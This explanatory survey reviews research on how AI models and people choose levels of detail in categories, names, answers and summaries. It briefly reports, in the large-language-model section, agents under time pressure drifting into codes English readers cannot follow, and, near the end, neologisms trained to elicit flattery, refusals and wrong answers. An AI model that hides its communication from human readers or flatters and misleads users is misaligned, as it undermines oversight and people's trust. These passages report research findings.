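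Part of the gap between 0.16 and 0.42 arises because the agents trained only for utility all developed vocabularies within a narrow range of granularity, while matching a language with few color words requires a coarse vocabulary. The agents trained on all three terms also came close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, but their training rewarded almost the same thing the test measured. The experiment shows that researchers can train agents to divide colors much as people do, but not that human languages developed this way, since Carlsson's simulated learners needed no complexity penalty.

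Limiting the number of signals gives less control, because a limit can force a vocabulary to be coarse, but raising it eventually stops making the vocabulary finer. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) varied how many symbols a population of agents could use. The agents succeeded about 20% of the time with two symbols and 76% with ten. With more than 35 available, they succeeded over 96% of the time but settled on using only 31 to 35.

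### Translating the signals into English

VQ-VIB tends to give similar things nearby signals. In the color game, the distance between two signals explained 97% of the variation in the distance between their colors, compared with 76% for a simpler design whose signals have no such arrangement (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*). The simpler design matched human color vocabularies equally well, but its listeners did worse at the same complexity.

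Because of this arrangement, a simple formula can translate between signals and words. In the 2025 paper, Tucker and colleagues used 25,000 photographs, each named by about 36 people. Most people called one of the pictures a "bird", and others called it a "duck". The researchers fitted a linear map between the agents' signals and GloVe, a standard system that represents each English word as a list of numbers. They then replaced the speaker with a program that picked one of the names people had given a photograph. That name was translated into a signal, and the trained listener had to choose the right photograph.

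The listener did better as the agents' own signals became more informative, but only until the signals were about as informative as the English names. Beyond that point the English speaker's vocabulary limited performance, since a listener that can tell ducks from geese gains little if it only hears "bird". The researchers also checked whether photographs with similar English names had similar signals. This agreement peaked when the signals were about as informative as English and then fell. An earlier workshop paper, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, had reported a similar threshold for complexity.

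However, when the researchers tested the agents on photographs of things whose names had never come up in training, accuracy generally kept rising as the signals became more informative. The best level of detail for talking to English speakers may therefore be too coarse for dealing with new kinds of objects.

No person took part in the translation test. The simulated speaker also chose names without considering the other photograph, whereas the speakers in Graf's naming game used more specific names when a similar object was present. An agent that matches the average informativeness of English names may still not match what a person says in a particular situation.

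### Letting people choose the level

The right granularity depends on the task, which designers may not know when they train a model. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) therefore trained image classifiers on fine categories, then gradually made the classifiers' internal signals coarser, saving versions along the way. For each new task, they took a saved version and trained it on a few labeled examples of the new categories.

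In one test, a model that had learned ten kinds of clothing had to sort them into tops, shoes and everything else. With one labeled example per class, accuracy peaked at about 70% with a vocabulary of intermediate granularity. The finest vocabulary used several signals for some kinds of clothing, including two for different types of handbag, so a single labeled handbag might teach the model little about the other type. A much coarser vocabulary used one signal for dresses, shirts and coats, so no classifier using that signal could put coats under "tops" and dresses under "everything else".

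The same pattern appeared when the model had to separate living from non-living things. But when the task had 20 categories, accuracy only fell as the signals became coarser, even with one example per class. Coarser signals therefore had an advantage only when there were few categories and few examples. With 50 examples per class, the finest version did nearly as well as any.

Software can choose a version by testing each one on some of the labeled examples, but this was unreliable with five or fewer examples per class. The researchers therefore asked 80 people, in four groups of 20, to choose among four saved versions for the clothing task. Some saw prototypes, pictures showing what each signal stood for. Others saw a graph of how accurately each version could reconstruct images.

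Of the people who saw prototypes, 55% chose the best version, compared with 10% of those who saw error scores for the same model and 25% expected from guessing. People who saw the scores often picked the version with the lowest error, a sensible reading of the graph, but that version's signals were too fine for this task. Prototypes from the original form of VQ-VIB didn't help people do better than chance, so the advantage depended on the researchers' newer design.

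The result comes from a single question. Participants also answered two others, but the finest version was correct for both, and people did well on them whatever they were shown. One of these asked for three unusual groups, including one that put pullovers, dresses and sneakers together. Although there were only three groups, they cut across the coarse categories the model had learned, so only the fine categories could be rearranged to fit.

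### One language for several levels

Each of Peng's saved versions works at only one level of detail, whereas a person can say "dog" in one sentence and "dalmatian" in the next. In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022) trained agents to switch levels within one language.

In their game, the speaker receives an object, such as a red dotted circle, and a list of which attributes matter. If only color and shape matter, the speaker has to communicate "red circle". The listener then has to find a red circle, perhaps a striped one, among ten other objects that don't fit the description. The agents did this with high accuracy and also handled some kinds of cases they had never practiced, such as leaving out a particular color for the first time. Accuracy on these cases was 85% when objects had three attributes with 16 possible values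 each, and 94% when they had four attributes with eight values each.

Messages were shorter for more general concepts, as when people say "circle" instead of "red circle". The agents also used one to three of their symbols mainly for general concepts, apparently to mark attributes as irrelevant, as someone might say "a circle of any color". The researchers hadn't rewarded this. But they told the speaker which attributes mattered, and working that out is often the hardest part of choosing a level for a real listener. The agents also received tidy lists of attributes instead of images.

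Gong and Gong (2026), in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, apply the idea to photographs by encoding each image as an ordered sequence. A small language model can write a caption of about eight words from the beginning of the sequence, and captions of up to about 180 words from longer portions. The full sequence is enough to reconstruct the image.

They prove that adding levels requires no extra bits only if each caption determines the next shorter one, so that images with the same longer caption also share the shorter one. If a short caption mentions two dogs and the longer one only "dogs", the code needs extra bits for the number. They therefore made each training caption by summarizing the next longer one.

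In the finished system, 94% of the details in short captions followed from the longer caption of the same image, compared with 45% to 61% for models that were only prompted for each length. In a smaller test, writing the training captions separately for each length lowered this consistency from 93% to 62%. Consistent captions can still be wrong or leave out what a reader needs. The system's captions scored lower for detail than those of two larger models, and Gong and Gong didn't ask people which captions they preferred.

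### What carries over to large language models

Gong and Gong's system shows that a small language model can learn to describe things at several consistent levels. Controlling granularity with λC is harder to transfer to large language models. VQ-VIB changes the vocabulary through training, but a large language model has already learned its words from human text, and someone using it through a chat window can't adjust λC.

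Language models also don't seem to find efficient vocabularies just by talking to each other. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), pairs of language-model agents had to invent signals for eight objects. Most speakers used six or fewer messages, so even a perfect listener could identify at most three quarters of the objects if all were equally common. Agents that could keep notes succeeded with only ten rounds of history to look back on, while agents without notes did no better when their history doubled from 20 to 40 rounds. Forgetting what they had agreed on was a bigger problem for the agents without notes than having too little experience.

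Pressure to be brief can make language models harder for people to understand. *GlossoGen* (2026) gave groups of agents a shared task and varied how much time they had. Agents built on models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 kept to English when they had plenty of time. When time was short, they drifted into codes that went beyond abbreviations and that an English reader couldn't easily follow, and they still failed most of the time. But in the color game, penalizing complexity made vocabularies more human-like. One likely reason for the difference is that VQ-VIB's agents started with no language, whereas these models already spoke English and could only move away from it. A time limit also rewards short messages rather than coarse concepts.

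Peng's method for letting people choose a level may be easier to transfer because it only requires showing them examples. Before reorganizing a folder, an assistant could sort ten files in three ways, from coarse to fine, and ask the user which looks right. Peng's participants chose among versions of a small image model with fixed categories, so we don't yet know whether this would work for a user's own files. The assistant would also have to apply the chosen level to the rest of the folder. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark for steering models at three levels of detail, reports that success at a coarse level doesn't guarantee success at finer ones.

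## Measuring how finely AI models categorize and answer

Large language models learn words from people, so they might divide the world into categories as people do. Some researchers have tested this by examining how models represent words internally, and others by asking models to name things or answer questions. The two approaches can give very different impressions, even when both use ideas from the information bottleneck.

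### Categories inside language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with data from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", fitted into 34 categories, such as "bird" and "furniture". The models ranged from BERT (2018) to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers could use only open models because they needed each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words.

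The researchers used a standard algorithm called k-means to group items with similar embeddings. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical groups. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings at a model's input and about 0.55 at whichever layer agreed best. The large version of BERT reached 0.60, although some of the other models are 200 times its size. Size made no consistent difference in English, but larger models did better when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

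All the models therefore seem to group things partly as people do, but it is hard to say how closely. In the paper's table of individual models, no score for the input embeddings is above 0.29 and most are below 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The test also can't measure how finely a model divides things, because the researchers set the algorithm to make as many groups as people had categories.

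The models did worse at reproducing differences within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". For most of the newer models, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. It was between 0.35 and 0.44 for Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013. The layers that separated categories best tended to match human typicality ratings less well.

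These correlations don't rule out that the models encode what a typical bird is. The researchers didn't ask the models, which may store the information in a form that the distance between two embeddings doesn't capture.

Finally, Shani and colleagues measured how efficiently the groups compress the items, using a score in which lower is better:

score = I(X;C) + β × distortion

I(X;C) is the mutual information between an item and its group, which measures the complexity of the grouping. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the center of its group. With β set to 1, the groups made from the models' embeddings always scored better than the human categories. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

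However, this comparison favors the models from the start, because k-means looks for the groups with the smallest squared distances, which is exactly what the score counts as low distortion. Suppose a model's embeddings place four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 2, the penguin at 6 and the seal at 8. People sort them into birds and mammals, while k-means puts neighbors together:

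| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin, bat and seal | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The human grouping scores worse only because this model puts flying animals close together. If we used distances from someone who thinks of robins and penguins as similar, the human grouping could easily score better. The score therefore measures how well a set of categories fits one model's embeddings. Human categories are unlikely to fit those embeddings better than groups chosen to fit them.

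Shani and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a model's score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation across 13 models was −0.20, well within what chance could produce. They take this as a sign that efficient compression doesn't make a model more capable. It may also mean that the score doesn't capture the kind of efficiency that matters for capability.

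### Color names from language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested how 39 models name colors. The models included Google's Gemini 2.0 and open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 2 families. For each of the 330 color chips in the World Color Survey, a model received three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, and had to choose one of 14 English color words.

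Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model used color words much as English speakers do. Many other models made coarser distinctions, and some smaller ones had no coherent categories. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally matched English better, but even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, matched it poorly. One Olmo 2 model's color categories were closer to those of Mayoruna, another language in the survey, than to those of English.

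The four best models did much worse when Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the colors' red, green and blue values with coordinates designed so that the distance between two colors matches how different they look to people. Web pages usually specify colors by their red, green and blue values, so the models had probably seen far more examples in that format. A model can thus seem to share our categories but fail to apply them when someone describes the same things in another way.

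To find out whether models only repeat the categories in their training data, the researchers had them pass on invented vocabularies:

1. The researchers randomly assign made-up words, such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", to a sample of colors, with six examples for each word on average.
2. The model sees these examples and labels all 330 colors. The prompt calls the three numbers "features" and doesn't mention color.
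3. A random sample of the model's labels becomes the set of examples for the next "generation", in which the same model starts again without seeing the earlier ones.

Each chain started with 2 to 14 words and ran for up to 13 generations. The procedure copied an earlier experiment in which people's vocabularies came to resemble real languages.

All four large models tested this way turned random vocabularies into efficient ones, mostly within about four generations. Gemini's final vocabularies covered roughly the same range of complexity as human languages. Those of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B drifted toward the coarse end. With four smaller models, 19 of 20 chains ended with the same word for every color.

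The coarse vocabularies could mean that these models favor simple categories, or that they lost track of the examples. Losing track probably explains a good part of the result. With 14 words, a model had to use 84 examples at once, and only Gemini sometimes repeated at least 80% of the labels it had just seen. Vocabularies also collapsed more often when the researchers left the model's latest answers out of the prompt. Newer models that make better use of long prompts might keep more words.

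The chains also had no listener. Carlsson's simulated learners needed a communication game to keep their vocabularies from becoming too simple. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest adding communication to their method, which would show whether communication has the same effect on language models.

Carlsson and colleagues also showed that a color vocabulary can be efficient just because it groups similar colors together, so Imel and Zaslavsky compared the models with a simple program that gives each color the label of the nearest example. In the 14-word chains, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, while those of the other three models were less human-like. Shifting the boundaries of Gemini's final vocabularies around the color circle made them less efficient, but this test was inconclusive for the other models. The evidence for a human-like tendency toward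 efficiency is therefore much stronger for Gemini 2.0 than for the rest.

Gemini might have recognized the numbers as colors and used what it knew about color words. The researchers also gave it 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It struggled when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, and the researchers attribute this to the lack of online text linking such numbers to something visible. When it saw pictures instead, its categories became more compact from one generation to the next. This suggests that the tendency extends beyond color, though the researchers haven't measured whether the circle categories are efficient.

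### Why the two studies disagree

Shani and colleagues conclude that human categories are less efficient than those of language models, while Imel and Zaslavsky treat human color vocabularies as close to the best possible and ask whether models can match them. Both can be right about their own measurements, because they measured different things:

| | Shani and colleagues | Imel and Zaslavsky |
|---|---|---|
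| What they examined | Embeddings of words | Labels that models gave to colors |
| How they measured errors | Distances between a model's embeddings | Distances in human color perception |
| Human categories | 34 categories from psychology experiments | Color vocabularies of whole languages |
| Human categories compared with the optimum | Less efficient than the models' groups | Nearly optimal |

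The second row matters most. Imel and Zaslavsky score a vocabulary by how well a listener with human color vision could identify the color the speaker meant, so a model that groups colors in a way people find strange will score badly. Shani and colleagues use similarity as measured by the model, so people score badly wherever their judgments of similarity differ from the model's measurements.

The earlier study of Dutch and French names for containers, which did measure everyday objects by human standards, found the names fairly efficient.

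The human categories also differ. People use color words to tell each other which color they mean, and those words cover every color. Psychologists chose the 34 categories, such as "furniture" and "bird", for experiments, and many are broader than the names people normally give to single objects. Even with a fairer measure, these categories would be weak evidence about whether everyday vocabularies are efficient.

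A model's embeddings and its behavior can also differ. Shani and colleagues found that most of the embeddings' agreement with human categories appeared early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Imel and Zaslavsky found that color naming in a later 32-billion-parameter Olmo model hardly improved during the first phase of training, then jumped within 1,000 steps of the second phase, which included examples of instructions. The two studies covered different models and different kinds of things, but a model may well represent a category long before it uses that category in its answers.

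The naming results are more relevant to someone talking to an assistant, since that person depends on the words it uses. Embeddings matter more to a programmer who uses them to sort documents into folders, because the distances between them determine which documents are grouped together. Neither study shows what level of detail a model would use without constraints, since one fixed the number of groups and the other supplied the list of words.

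### Default names for pictures

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) examined free-form descriptions of pictures by two open models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D. Each model was shown 28,250 pictures, 50 for each of 565 everyday categories. The prompt asked for a description of the main subject "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's name, as in "an airplane on a runway".

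Llama used the basic-level name for 60% of the pictures and Molmo for 52%. Both used it a few percentage points more often for living things than for other objects. Because both figures are above 50%, the researchers conclude that the models share the human preference for the basic level.

The preference is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The researchers didn't separate the remaining answers into those that were more specific, more general or wrong. They also didn't ask people to name the same pictures. Rosch's students gave basic-level names about 98% of the time, though with different pictures and a different scoring method.

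When the prompt asked the models to act as experts on whatever the picture showed, basic-level names fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues compare this drop to the effect of expertise in people, which Tanaka and Taylor found to be in the same direction but far larger. The expert prompt also made the models state their profession first, and the researchers cut off every answer at 30 tokens, so some answers may have ended before the name appeared.

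Like Rosch's students, the models weren't helping anyone pick out a picture, so we can't tell from the results whether the models would say "dalmatian" if a greyhound were also present.

### Mistakes that disappear one level up

A model that gives the wrong specific answer may still get the broader category right. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure this. The method starts with a hierarchy that people have agreed on, such as one that places "oak" under "tree". It then finds the probability of each broader concept by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to the specific answers under it. If a model gives 60% to one kind of tree and 20% to each of two others, the total for "tree" is 100%.

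Their first metric, abstraction match, is the amount of uncertainty that disappears when we move up a level:

abstraction match = average of (entropy over specific concepts − entropy over broader concepts)

They illustrate it with three pictures for which an image classifier split its probability in roughly the same way, about 60%, 20% and 20%. If we assume that "shark" got the 60% in the second picture, the results in bits are:

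| Where the probability went | Entropy over specific concepts | Entropy one level up | Abstraction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Three things from different groups | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

In the first picture, the classifier's best guess is wrong if the tree belongs to one of the two less likely kinds. Moving up a level to "tree" would remove the error, and the classifier could give that answer with full confidence. In the third picture, moving up a level doesn't help. The classifier may have mixed up things that share a color, such as an elephant and a mushroom.

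The classifier was a ResNet20, a small type of network from the mid-2010s. It was right about 68% of the time on a standard set of tiny pictures with 100 categories in 20 groups. It was confident in one category or one group for nearly half of the pictures, but these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Most of its mistakes were therefore on pictures where it confused different groups, and naming a group instead of a category wouldn't have avoided them.

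A low abstraction match can also come from a problem with the hierarchy. For example, the hierarchy separates sharks from dolphins because sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals, but they look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide. It also splits vehicles into two groups only because each group must have exactly five members. Boggust and colleagues suggest changing the hierarchy in such cases if the user cares more about appearance than biology.

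A high abstraction match doesn't mean that an error is harmless, since the metric only measures distance in a taxonomy. A model that can't decide between a death cap and an edible *Amanita* would score very well because all its uncertainty disappears at the level of the genus, even though a cook's safety depends on telling the two species apart.

The second metric, concept co-confusion, is high for pairs of concepts that a model often mixes up. It is the entropy of the two concepts' probabilities, divided by its maximum possible value. A split of 60% and 40% gives 0.97, while 90% and 10% gives 0.47. Researchers who applied it to language models were surprised to find high values for pairs of professions such as lawyer and painter, and suspected the training data was responsible.

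The third, subgraph preference, is the share of cases in which a model's most probable answer from one part of the hierarchy is more probable than its top answer from another. Boggust and colleagues used it to test whether the older language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 prefer specific answers. An earlier benchmark had compared one specific answer with one general one, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" as the location of a ski resort. The large version of BERT gave the specific location a higher probability in only 42% of those comparisons. When the researchers compared every correct answer at least as specific as "Alberta" with every more general one, the figure for the same model rose to 97%. A claim that a model "prefers" specific answers therefore means little without a list of the answers compared.

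The models' specific answers were often wrong. For professions, the large BERT model's top answer was correct, at any level of detail, in only about 1% of cases, and was some other profession in the rest. In one of these cases, all of the model's probability went to various kinds of artist, so "artist" would have been a safe answer. A researcher who tried the method suggested having models give the most specific answer whose total probability passes a threshold. Goldsmith and colleagues proposed a similar rule for how people answer from memory.

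The same hierarchies could also help train models. Boggust and colleagues cite work in which models generalized better after researchers built human abstractions into their training.

### Coarser answers when a model is unsure

Most tests of factual knowledge accept only one level of detail. If the expected answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" is "Westcliff-on-Sea", a model that answers "Essex" gets no credit, although Westcliff is in Essex. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA QA, a test that accepts answers at several levels. Most of its roughly 12,000 questions have two or three coarser answers besides the original. A language model wrote the coarser answers. The researchers checked those for a sample of 124 questions and found them all correct, though some were trivial or not really coarser.

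An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. It also gets a score for informativeness:

informativeness = exp(−λ × (i − 1))

Here i is the position of the matching answer, counting from the finest, and λ sets how quickly the value falls. With λ at 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" scores 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. A wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero.

The researchers tested two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. When the models answered in the ordinary way, they nearly always gave a specific answer, right or wrong, so counting coarser answers as correct raised their accuracy by only about five points.

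Yona and colleagues then tried a method they call decoding with response aggregation, or DRAG. The model answers the same question several times, and a second step looks for the most informative answer consistent with all the replies. For example, when they asked ChatGPT for an economist's date of birth, it gave three different days, all in 1958. The combined answer is "1958", which is correct even though all three days were wrong.

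These are the approximate results for the medium-sized PaLM 2. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others:

| Method | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct but coarse | Correct and finest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 36% | 20% | 5% | 39% |
| DRAG | 36% | 7% | 20% | 37% |

Both alternatives reduced errors by about the same amount, but DRAG usually gave a coarse answer where the other method gave none. Simply telling the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty also produced many more coarse answers, so some of the benefit doesn't require combining several replies.

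DRAG also replaced some correct specific answers with coarser ones. By these figures, it is more informative than ordinary answering only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as the finest. That assumption seems reasonable for a date of birth. But GRANOLA sets an answer's value by its position in a list, regardless of what the listener needs. It would give partial credit for "*Amanita*", which is of little use to a cook who doesn't know the genus.

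With DRAG, the models stayed accurate even about obscure people and places, although they rarely got the details right. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that the models know something about rare subjects, but less precisely. They acknowledge that some coarse answers could be guesses, since a Russian-sounding name alone suggests that someone was born in Russia.

DRAG offers no control over how often the answers are wrong. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add this by choosing the level of detail to meet a target error rate. Their method also starts by asking a model the same question many times, then works as follows:

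1. It groups replies that mean the same thing and starts from the most common one.
2. It adds other replies one or more at a time, beginning with those closest in meaning, to form larger and larger sets.
3. A language model writes a statement for each set that covers the replies in it and excludes the rest.
4. The researchers decide what share of all the replies a set must include, and the system gives the statement for the smallest set that includes enough.

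Suppose a model answers "When did Brexit happen?" ten times, saying 2020 five times, 2016 three times and 2019 twice. The required share then determines the answer:

| Required share of replies | Years in the set | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2020 | "In 2020" |
| 70% | 2019 and 2020 | "In 2019 or 2020" |
| 100% | 2016, 2019 and 2020 | "Between 2016 and 2020" |

The method adds 2019 before 2016, even though the model generated 2016 more often. Adding the most common replies first would give "2016 or 2020", which is awkward for the same reason that "redow" is a poor concept. Jiang and colleagues found that sets built in order of frequency were unnecessarily hard to describe in a less specific statement.

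To choose the required share, the researchers try several values on questions whose answers they know, and keep those for which a statistical test shows that the error rate is below the target. The share therefore depends on how often the answers were wrong, rather than on the model's stated confidence, which may be too high. But the guarantee applies only to the average over questions similar to the test questions. It doesn't protect a user who asks about something different, and some answers can still be riskier than others.

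The target also limits only how often answers are false, so a system can meet it with answers too vague to use. Jiang and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. Their accuracy measure deliberately doesn't penalize general answers, so the result shows that the smaller model was better at avoiding false statements, but not that it knew more.

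Both methods treat disagreement between a model's replies as a sign of uncertainty. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, DRAG will return it unchanged. Jiang and colleagues' calibration would count such errors and might then require a larger share of the replies to agree, but this can't make an answer coarser when all the replies already agree.

### What summaries lose at each level

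Writing a summary requires choosing a level of detail for a whole document. To measure what gets lost, *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that only someone with the right information could answer.

One experiment used passages of about 5,000 tokens from a standard reading test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke each passage into a hierarchy of statements, with the main points at the top and finer details below, and wrote multiple-choice questions about each statement. The models being tested then summarized the passage at several lengths, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, tried to answer the questions using only the summary. The rate is the number of words in the summary, and the distortion is the share of questions GPT-4.1-mini got wrong.

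The researchers also define an ideal summary for each level of the hierarchy. Suppose a level has four statements of 5, 8, 12 and 20 words. A summary that answers two of the four questions needs at least 13 words, the combined length of the two shortest statements. Answering three takes at least 25 words, and answering all four takes 45. The gap between this ideal and a model's actual summaries shows how much the model could improve.

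This ideal treats all statements at one level as equally important, so it always includes the short ones first, even though a reader might care most about the 20-word statement. The researchers can give different levels different weights, but they leave those weights to be chosen for each task.

Larger models generally made better use of extra words. Smaller models such as GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as larger ones in summaries of under 300 words, but improved little beyond 500 words. In some cases, longer summaries led to more wrong answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that the additional text may have contained inconsistencies or invented details that caused the model answering the questions to make mistakes.

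Testing each level separately could reveal when a summary keeps minor details but drops the main point, which would not be visible in a single accuracy score. But GPT-5.2 selected the main points, and no people took part. A lawyer and a historian might arrange the same passage's contents quite differently, so a summary that scores well on GPT-5.2's hierarchy might not meet either reader's needs.

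The researchers also used these hierarchies to find the parts of a passage relevant to a question. GPT-4.1-mini moved down from the general statements to the specific ones, picked the most relevant, and answered from the original text those statements were based on. For a given amount of text, this method led to fewer wrong answers than the alternatives they tried. Selecting sentences by embedding similarity worked well when the model could read only a little text, but adding more sentences soon stopped helping.

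## Choosing names for the concepts inside a model

Tests of how AI models categorize things usually start from human words, such as "bird" or "blue", and check how closely the model's groups match them. But a model may group things in ways that no human word describes. Researchers have tried coining words for such groups, teaching them through examples, and breaking a model's internal states into parts small enough to label. With any of these methods, they have to decide how much a single name should cover.

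### Words between the wiring and the behavior

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for coining new words, or neologisms, some to teach models human concepts and others to let people refer to machine concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a word. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

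A useful word has to apply often and still be specific enough to inform the listener. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" applies to everything. Chess players' "fork", an attack on two pieces at once, falls in between. The paper compares the chair word to a complete account of a network's calculations, and "thing" to tests that look only at its inputs and outputs. Rate-distortion theory describes this tradeoff, but the paper offers no way to calculate how specific a word should be.

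To add a word to a language model, the researchers give it a new embedding (its list of numbers) and train only that:

1. They write requests that contain the new word.
2. They pair each request with one response that has the desired property and one that lacks it.
3. Training adjusts the embedding to make the preferred response more likely than the other, and leaves the rest of the model alone.

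A user who never types the new word therefore gets exactly the original model.

The "length" word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words." Google's Gemma model never met the limits on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. The researchers also trained a "diversity" word on varied answers from a stronger model, then asked Gemma to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma strongly favors 5 and 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even with 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

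Length and diversity already have good English names, so these results show that a new word can control a model better than existing words do, but not that it can name something people had no word for. A word for the kind of response Gemma rates highly came closer to doing that. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the best and worst of them. Gemma's responses then averaged 3.8 out of 5 on its own scale when it was asked for an "extremely" good response, in this new sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for an "extremely not" good one. Training hadn't included the negated phrase, so the word worked with ordinary grammar. But people still have to study the responses to find out which qualities Gemma scores highly.

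### Four objections to new words

The evidence so far is mixed on whether larger models come to share our concepts without any help. In Imel and Zaslavsky's tests, larger models generally named colors more like English speakers do, but Shani and colleagues found that size made no consistent difference to how well embeddings matched English categories. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between our concepts and those of machines will widen as machines surpass people, since we can't yet do what those machines can. But surpassing people wouldn't necessarily widen the gap, because a machine can also outperform us by calculating more with familiar concepts.

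Critics could also say that existing words are enough, because we can describe any new concept in a sentence or a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but expect unwieldy descriptions. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This reply is convincing for concepts that come up often, but for a rare one, writing a paragraph once takes less effort than teaching everyone a word. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

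Hewitt and colleagues object to the view that researchers need a complete map of a network's parts and what each one does. They argue that such maps don't scale well to large models, and that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it well. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI researchers can record every number in a network and rerun it with any part changed. But nobody could read a map of a large model from end to end, so someone would still have to summarize it.

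Finally, some researchers think the ideal is an exact account of the mechanism and that any abstraction falls short of it. Hewitt and colleagues ask which level would count as exact, since one could describe a network by its layers, its circuits, its code or the atoms in its chips. Their question shows that more detail isn't always better, but not that words are the right level for every purpose. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw may need detail that a convenient word leaves out.

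### Asking a model what its new word means

Models can sometimes describe these words themselves. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts on a small Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and had it answer twelve questions about the word. A stronger model summarized the answers into a description.

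To check these accounts, the researchers replaced the new word in a request with its synonym or description and measured whether the behavior stayed the same. In the table, 0% means the model's ordinary behavior and 100% means the behavior in the training examples:

| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
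| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

For one-sentence answers, the ordinary average was 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so 98% corresponds to about two sentences.

Most of the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing vocabulary is enough if a description can be a paragraph long. But the model may not have known what its words meant. The survey questions contained the new word, so the answers could display the behavior as well as describe it. For example, if a model answers in fragments, its answers show that the word means "short", regardless of their content. The researchers suspect that something like this happened with "like".

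Some synonyms looked strange, such as "lack", which the model gave in an early, informal test for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also made the answers of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on machines.

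Other odd synonyms may reflect a new word's starting point more than the meaning it learned, because each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and the model gave its synonyms as "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

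One new word stood for responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. Requests using the word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests that gave Gemma five examples instead. For short answers, examples worked better than a new word, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74%. New words therefore seem most useful for concepts that are hard to convey in other ways.

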